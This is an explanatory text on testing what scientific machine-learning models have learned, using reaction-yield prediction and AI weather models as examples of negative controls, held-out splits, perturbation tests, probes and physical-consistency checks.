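For people who smoked more than two packs a day, the risk of lung cancer was at least 60 times that of non-smokers, so a gene that explained the difference would have to be at least 60 times as common among them. Nobody had found a trait with nearly that large a difference. A gene also could not easily explain why lung cancer had risen so steeply within a few decades, after cigarettes became popular, or why people who gave up smoking had a lower risk than those who continued. Later studies of identical twins tested more directly Fisher's idea that genes explained the link. In a Nordic study from 2017, twins who had smoked developed lung cancer at about five times the rate of their siblings who had not.

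In 1964 an expert committee advising the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. It had no randomised trial of smoking, but the effect was too large for any plausible confounder to explain, and several independent kinds of evidence agreed.

Cornfield's argument gives much less protection to small effects. In 2017 Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding published a simple version for any risk ratio R above 1. If a hidden confounder is equally strongly related to the supposed cause and to the outcome, both of those risk ratios must be at least

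$$R + \sqrt{R(R-1)}$$

to explain the whole association. For smoking, with R = 9, this is about 17.5. The nurses who took hormones had a 39% lower rate of coronary events, which corresponds to R = 1/0.61, or 1.64, and a minimum of about 2.7. Differences in wealth and health between women who do and do not choose hormones could conceivably be that large.

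## How to test what a trained model has learned

Researchers can experiment on a trained model as often as they like, even when they cannot experiment on the physical system it describes. They can give it meaningless inputs, change one input at a time or switch off part of its network. These tests show what the model's predictions depend on, but learning what the physical system depends on requires intervening on that system. In the rainfall example, raising the probe's reading in the model's input makes the model predict wetter soil, but raising the reading on the real probe does not change the soil's moisture.

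A test can expose a false relation by showing that the model depends on a factor that cannot affect the outcome, or ignores one that must affect it.

### Random numbers in place of chemistry

A negative control for a model replaces its meaningful inputs with meaningless ones. If the model stays accurate, its original accuracy was not evidence that it used the inputs' meaning. In 2018, a control of this kind led to a dispute about predicting the yields of chemical reactions.

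In *Predicting reaction performance in C–N cross-coupling using machine learning* (2018), Ahneman, Estrada and colleagues studied the Buchwald–Hartwig reaction, in which a palladium catalyst joins a nitrogen compound to a ring-shaped molecule. Drug chemists value the reaction, but compounds called isoxazoles can interfere with it. The researchers used a robot to combine 15 starting materials, 4 ligands (molecules that attach to the palladium), 3 bases and 23 isoxazole additives, giving 4,608 reactions including controls. They described each reaction with 120 calculated properties of its molecules, such as electric charges and vibration frequencies. A random forest trained on a random 70% of the reactions predicted the yields of the rest with an R² of 0.92. When they trained it on reactions with 15 of the additives and tested it on reactions with the other eight, R² was still 0.83.

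In *Comment on “Predicting reaction performance in C–N cross-coupling using machine learning”*, Chuang and Keiser (2018) replaced each molecule's properties with random numbers. The resulting model was almost as accurate as the original on the random split, and its overall score on the eight new additives was similar.

The original team explained the first result in *Response to Comment on “Predicting reaction performance in C–N cross-coupling”* (Estrada, Ahneman and colleagues, 2018). Each additive took part in 180 combinations, so a random split puts about 126 of them in the training data and 54 in the test data. Each molecule has the same random numbers wherever it appears, so the numbers identify it, and the model can learn what yield reactions with that molecule usually give. If each yield were simply the sum of one contribution from each molecule in the reaction, the model would need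 to learn only 45 contributions from about 3,000 reactions.

A label that only names a molecule gives the model no information about molecules missing from its training data, so the best it can do for them is predict an average. Estrada and colleagues found that six of the eight new additives gave average yields, so this prediction worked well. For an additive that mildly inhibited the reaction, the model given chemical properties had an R² of 0.90, compared with 0.31 for a model given only labels.

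The additives were spread over three plates, and the eight in the original test came from the third. Chuang and Keiser also tried holding out the second plate, and the R² of the chemical model fell to 0.19. The reply pointed out that all four of the additives that severely reduce yields, known as reaction poisons, were on that plate, so the training data contained no example of one. Moving a single poison into the training data raised R² to 0.64. The researchers then built 14 test sets, with one, two or three of the four poisons in the training data:

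| How the model described the additive | Average R² for new additives |
|---|---|
| Chemical properties | 0.63 |
| Not at all | 0.54 |
| Random numbers | 0.47 |
| Labels | 0.36 |

Chemical properties therefore helped, but the gain was modest. Labels and random numbers did worse than no description, so the fairest comparison is with no description, 0.63 versus 0.54. The researchers also designed these test sets after the criticism, to include more extreme yields.

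As a further control, Estrada and colleagues shuffled the yields among the reactions, and R² fell to −0.01. This shows that the chemical properties carry some information about yields. But a model built on random numbers that serve only as labels would pass the same test, because shuffling also breaks the link between labels and yields. The test therefore can't distinguish a model that has learned chemistry from one that uses the properties only as labels.

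According to UCSF's *Training computers to think more like scientists* (2019), Keiser said that the random-number test did not show chemical features to be irrelevant, only that the study had failed to prove their role. Olexandr Isayev, a chemist outside both teams, told Chemistry World that the truth was probably somewhere in between. In *Adversarial Controls for Scientific Machine Learning*, Chuang and Keiser went on to recommend such tests for research in general.

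### Holding out whole groups

The original team's laboratory later adopted a harder test, described in *Predicting Reaction Yields via Supervised Learning* (Żurański, Martinez Alvarado and colleagues, 2021). The researchers held out one additive at a time, with all 180 of its reactions, and trained models on the rest. In this test, models given chemical properties did only 2–6% better than models given random numbers. The typical error ranged from 5 to 25 percentage points, depending on the additive. On a second set of 740 reactions with 37 alcohols, no model was significantly better than averaging the yields of other alcohols under the same conditions.

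A model that learns only each group's average can score well on a random split but poorly on a split that holds out whole groups. Suppose an outcome is the sum of a group's own level, with variance 3, and independent noise with variance 1. On a random split, the model's error variance is about 1, so its R² is about 0.75. For a new group, the model can only guess the overall average, so its error variance is 4 and its R² is 0.

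The split between training and test data should match the model's intended use. Researchers should test a model meant for new molecules on held-out molecules, and one meant for other hospitals on held-out hospitals. Jablonka's audit of materials data supports holding out research groups. For forecasts, the test cases should come from later dates than the training data. Today's weather resembles yesterday's, so a random split of days would put near-copies in both sets. The weather model Pangu-Weather was trained on the years 1979 to 2017, which leaves later years for testing. Żurański and colleagues add that researchers must choose the inputs afresh for each split, because choosing them with all the data leaks information about the test cases into training.

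The reaction data show that such scores need interpretation. The low score on the second plate came largely from a gap in the training data, and the similar scores on the third plate from an easy test. Splitting data by date cannot expose a confounder that acts the same way before and after the cut. For example, carbon dioxide and sea temperature kept rising together after the cut.

*Generic Vision and Cross-Attention for Reaction Yield Prediction* (2026) still used a random 70/30 split of the reactions in this data set.

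### Disturbing a weather model

Researchers can also change a model's inputs and compare its response with known physics. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, did this with Pangu-Weather, which was trained to make accurate forecasts without any physical laws imposed. In the real atmosphere, a local disturbance takes time to reach distant places. Because the training didn't require this delay, Hakim and Masanam expected the model to respond all over the globe at once.

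They started from an average atmosphere x̄, such as the mean of many winters. The model would normally change this state, so they subtracted that change at every step:

$$x(t+1) = N(x(t)) - \big[N(\bar{x}) - \bar{x}\big] + f$$

Here N is the model's forecast one step ahead and f is an optional steady push. Without a push, x̄ stays constant, so any departure from it results from the disturbance the researchers add.

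In the first experiment, they warmed the tropical air around Indonesia by 0.1 °C per day. After five days, the response was small and stayed near the heating. By day 20, a chain of waves had spread into both hemispheres, much as theory predicts.

In the second, they placed a trough of low pressure high above the western North Pacific in winter. A storm formed at the surface east of the trough, and smaller storms followed behind. Under summer conditions the storms were much weaker.

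The third experiment tested a basic balance between wind and pressure. Meteorologists describe pressure aloft by the height at which it falls to a given value, such as 500 hectopascals (hPa). Hakim and Masanam lowered this height by 100 metres in one region and left the wind unchanged. After an hour, air was flowing towards the low at about 5 metres per second. Over the next five hours it sped up and turned clockwise, until it flowed nearly parallel to the low's contours. The Earth's rotation turns moving air this way, and the timing was about right for that latitude.

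In the last experiment, on Atlantic hurricanes, areas of low pressure weaker than about 5 hPa did not intensify, but stronger ones quickly became hurricanes. When the researchers removed all the water vapour from the air, a low that had previously intensified died away. Real hurricanes also need moisture, since condensing vapour supplies their heat.

All four responses were realistic, but that judgment is only qualitative because Hakim and Masanam did not run the same experiments in a physics-based model. The average atmosphere is smoother than any single state in the training data, so it is unlikely that the model was replaying past weather.

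*Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models* (2026) tested larger disturbances by adding strong random noise to the inputs of several models. Pangu-Weather reduced the noise but settled into physically unrealistic weather. Aurora returned to realistic weather, even when its starting point was a picture of a cat. Since a model can produce plausible weather from an input unrelated to weather, plausible output alone is weak evidence of a physical response.

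Diggikar, Halem and Raman (2026), in *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency*, used a more demanding test on four models. They let each model run for 30 days, by which time its forecast had drifted far from the real weather. For the next 30 days they replaced its temperatures every six hours with values from a reconstruction of the actual weather. Warm air takes up more room than cold air, so correct temperatures should lead to correct pressure heights. These in turn determine the pressure differences that drive the wind. In a separate run, they corrected the winds instead. The table gives the reduction in error compared with an uncorrected run, and a negative number means that the error grew:

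| Model | Wind near the equator, after correcting temperature | Pressure height, after correcting temperature | Temperature, after correcting wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 52% | 66% to 82% | 69% |
| Prithvi WxC | 31% | 41% to 68% | 71% |
| FourCastNet V2 | 6% | 19% to 40% | 55% |
| GraphCast | −8.5% | −162% to 5% | 28% |

Three models responded sensibly to corrected temperatures, but the corrections often made GraphCast's other fields worse. When Diggikar and colleagues corrected the temperature at all 37 of GraphCast's levels, its winds and pressures diverged to impossible values. This didn't happen when they left out the top 11 levels. The cause remains unclear.

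All the runs began on the same date, so another period might give different numbers. Replacing one field also creates combinations absent from the training data, so a bad response may reflect this unfamiliarity more than missing physics. A good response is also ambiguous, because temperature and wind are correlated in the training data and a model could use that correlation alone to improve one from the other.

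### Attribution maps and probes

An attribution map scores each input, or each part of an image, by its influence on the output. A common score is the derivative of the output with respect to the input, which describes only the effect of small changes. Suppose a model's output is x or 1, whichever is smaller. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, yet setting x to 0 changes the output from 1 to 0. For an image, the map shows where the network found its evidence but not what the evidence was. High scores over a lung could reflect the shape of the tissue or the exposure of the film.

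Correlations between inputs can also hide an input's importance. Żurański and colleagues measured the importance of each chemical property by replacing it with random numbers and retraining the model. Most scores were small and insignificant because other properties of the same molecule carried much of the same information. If two inputs were identical, replacing either one would not reduce the model's accuracy, so both would look useless even if the model needed one of them.

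A probe tests whether information can be recovered from a network's internal activity, but the network may not use that information. For example, a network could copy an input into its internal activity and then give that copy a weight of zero in every later step. A linear probe would recover the input perfectly, yet deleting the copy would not change any predictions.

A probe can also appear to find a quantity that the network never learned, because the probe is itself a trained model. If a regression uses p random numbers to predict an unrelated quantity in n cases, its expected R² on those cases is p/(n − 1). With 512 numbers and 1,000 cases, this is about 0.51. Testing the probe on new cases exposes this overfitting, but it does not show whether a flexible probe is doing the calculation itself. If the network encodes only a planet's distance r, such a probe can learn to output 1/r², although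 the network never computed a force.

Fine-tuning a network during a test can greatly change the result. In the exploding-star simulations by Internò and colleagues, a linear probe estimated the star's internal energy with an average error of about 140%. Fine-tuning cut the error to 18% by teaching the network the answer. The inductive bias probe also relies on fine-tuning.

One safeguard is to apply the same probe to the raw inputs. On simulated orbits, a linear probe's estimates of the force had a correlation of 0.45 with the true force when it used the raw inputs and 0.91 when it used the network's activity. The network had therefore made the force easier to estimate with a linear probe. But when Internò and colleagues gave the probe separate weights for each time step, the correlation rose to 0.96 with no change to the network, so a higher correlation does not necessarily mean that a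 network has learned more.

### Switching off parts of GraphCast

Researchers can test whether a model uses a piece of internal information by changing that information and seeing what happens to the output. Gu and Last (2026) did this with GraphCast in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a large collection. They labelled features by the weather that usually accompanied them.

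One feature was active at the same points of GraphCast's internal grid whatever the weather, even when the researchers shifted all the weather patterns to other longitudes. Removing it raised the error in two-day forecasts of the 500 hPa height by 19%, while removing another fixed feature of similar extent had almost no effect. GraphCast's accuracy thus depends partly on a feature with no known counterpart in the atmosphere.

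Other features did have a physical association, and GraphCast's storms depended on two of them. In forecasts of seven tropical cyclones, Gu and Last set a feature linked to convection to its level on days without storms, which reduced the predicted fall in central pressure by a median of 2.5 hPa. Doing the same to a feature linked to rotating air near the surface reduced it by a median of 3.0 hPa. For features that were active about as often but had no link to storms, the predicted fall changed by less than 0.1 hPa.

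GraphCast tends to underestimate how quickly such storms strengthen, so the researchers tried amplifying the features. Amplifying the convection feature reduced the error by a median of 51% with the best setting for each storm, but that setting was known only in hindsight. When the setting was chosen from the other storms, the median error was 7.4 hPa, worse than the 6.4 hPa of the unmodified forecast. Amplifying the rotation feature lowered the median error to 2.5 hPa, and a simple statistical correction that left the network unchanged lowered it to 2.3 hPa.

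Researchers label a model's features by what they correlate with, so a feature labelled "convection" may instead represent something that accompanies convection. Switching the feature off cannot distinguish between the two.

### Units, symmetry and conservation

A physical law cannot depend on the choice of units. If a researcher converts a model's inputs from metres to feet, the model's prediction should still describe the same event. Units also limit which laws are possible. The time a pendulum takes to swing through a small angle depends on its length L and on gravity g. The only combination of L and g with units of time is √(L/g), so the swing time must be a constant multiple of √(L/g).

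Tenachi and colleagues looked for signs that their four pretrained networks exploited such limits. If so, the networks' errors should depend on how many unit-free combinations the inputs can form. Instead, the errors varied with the number of columns in the table. The networks received only numbers, so they had no direct access to the units.

A false formula can have consistent units. In the formula for friction in shallow flows, the slope, the Froude number and the friction factor are all dimensionless, so any relation between them would pass a check of units.

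Conservation laws offer another check. Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *PhysMetrics.Weather*, use a forecast's surface pressure, which is the weight of the air above each square metre, to calculate the total mass of dry air. They divide the pressure by g, subtract the water vapour and add up the result over the globe. The total should stay constant, so a steady drift means that the model is creating or destroying air. Evaporation and rain change the amount of water in the air, so they compare its trend with the trend in a reconstruction of past weather. They make a similar comparison for the balance between wind and pressure, because real storms depart from perfect balance and a realistic model should depart from it by about as much.

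Symmetry can expose errors too, as when data from moving observers removed the false ninth term from the plasma equation. But any incomplete set of physical requirements may leave many laws possible, as Lassen, Thomson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations*. In the orbit example, each of the two laws of attraction conserves angular momentum and its own form of energy, and each treats all directions alike. A model that had learned the spring law would pass all three checks and still be wrong about gravity.

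Lassen and colleagues therefore propose an additional test. They search records of past weather for relations that predict how a process will develop, then check whether a model's forecasts preserve them. They applied this test to winds in the stratosphere around the North Pole, using 772 winter dates on which the circulation was close to normal. Forecasts from Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and FengWu each departed from the recorded relations in different ways, which the usual measures of forecast error had not revealed. The relations are correlations in a historical record, so a model could reproduce them all and still wrongly predict the effect of an intervention.

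### From the model to the laboratory

When the physics is unknown, a model's dependence on an input is only a hypothesis about the world. Ahneman and colleagues found that four of the five most important properties in their random forest suggested that additives were more harmful when they readily accepted electrons. The chemists guessed that these additives were reacting with the palladium catalyst, a reaction nobody had reported for isoxazoles, and they tested this hypothesis.

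The researchers mixed a palladium compound with two isoxazoles from opposite ends of the range for one of these properties. One did not react, and the other reacted within an hour. When they added a normal starting material as a competitor, the palladium attached to it and to the reactive isoxazole in roughly equal amounts. An additive that takes up the catalyst in this way can lower the yield.

Żurański and colleagues later noticed that the worst additives tended to have a hydrogen atom at a particular position, and suspected that palladium was helping convert them into other compounds. They added the expected product of one such conversion to the reaction, and it severely reduced the yield. The model's plots had not identified that compound, and the chemists concede that they might have made these observations without a model.
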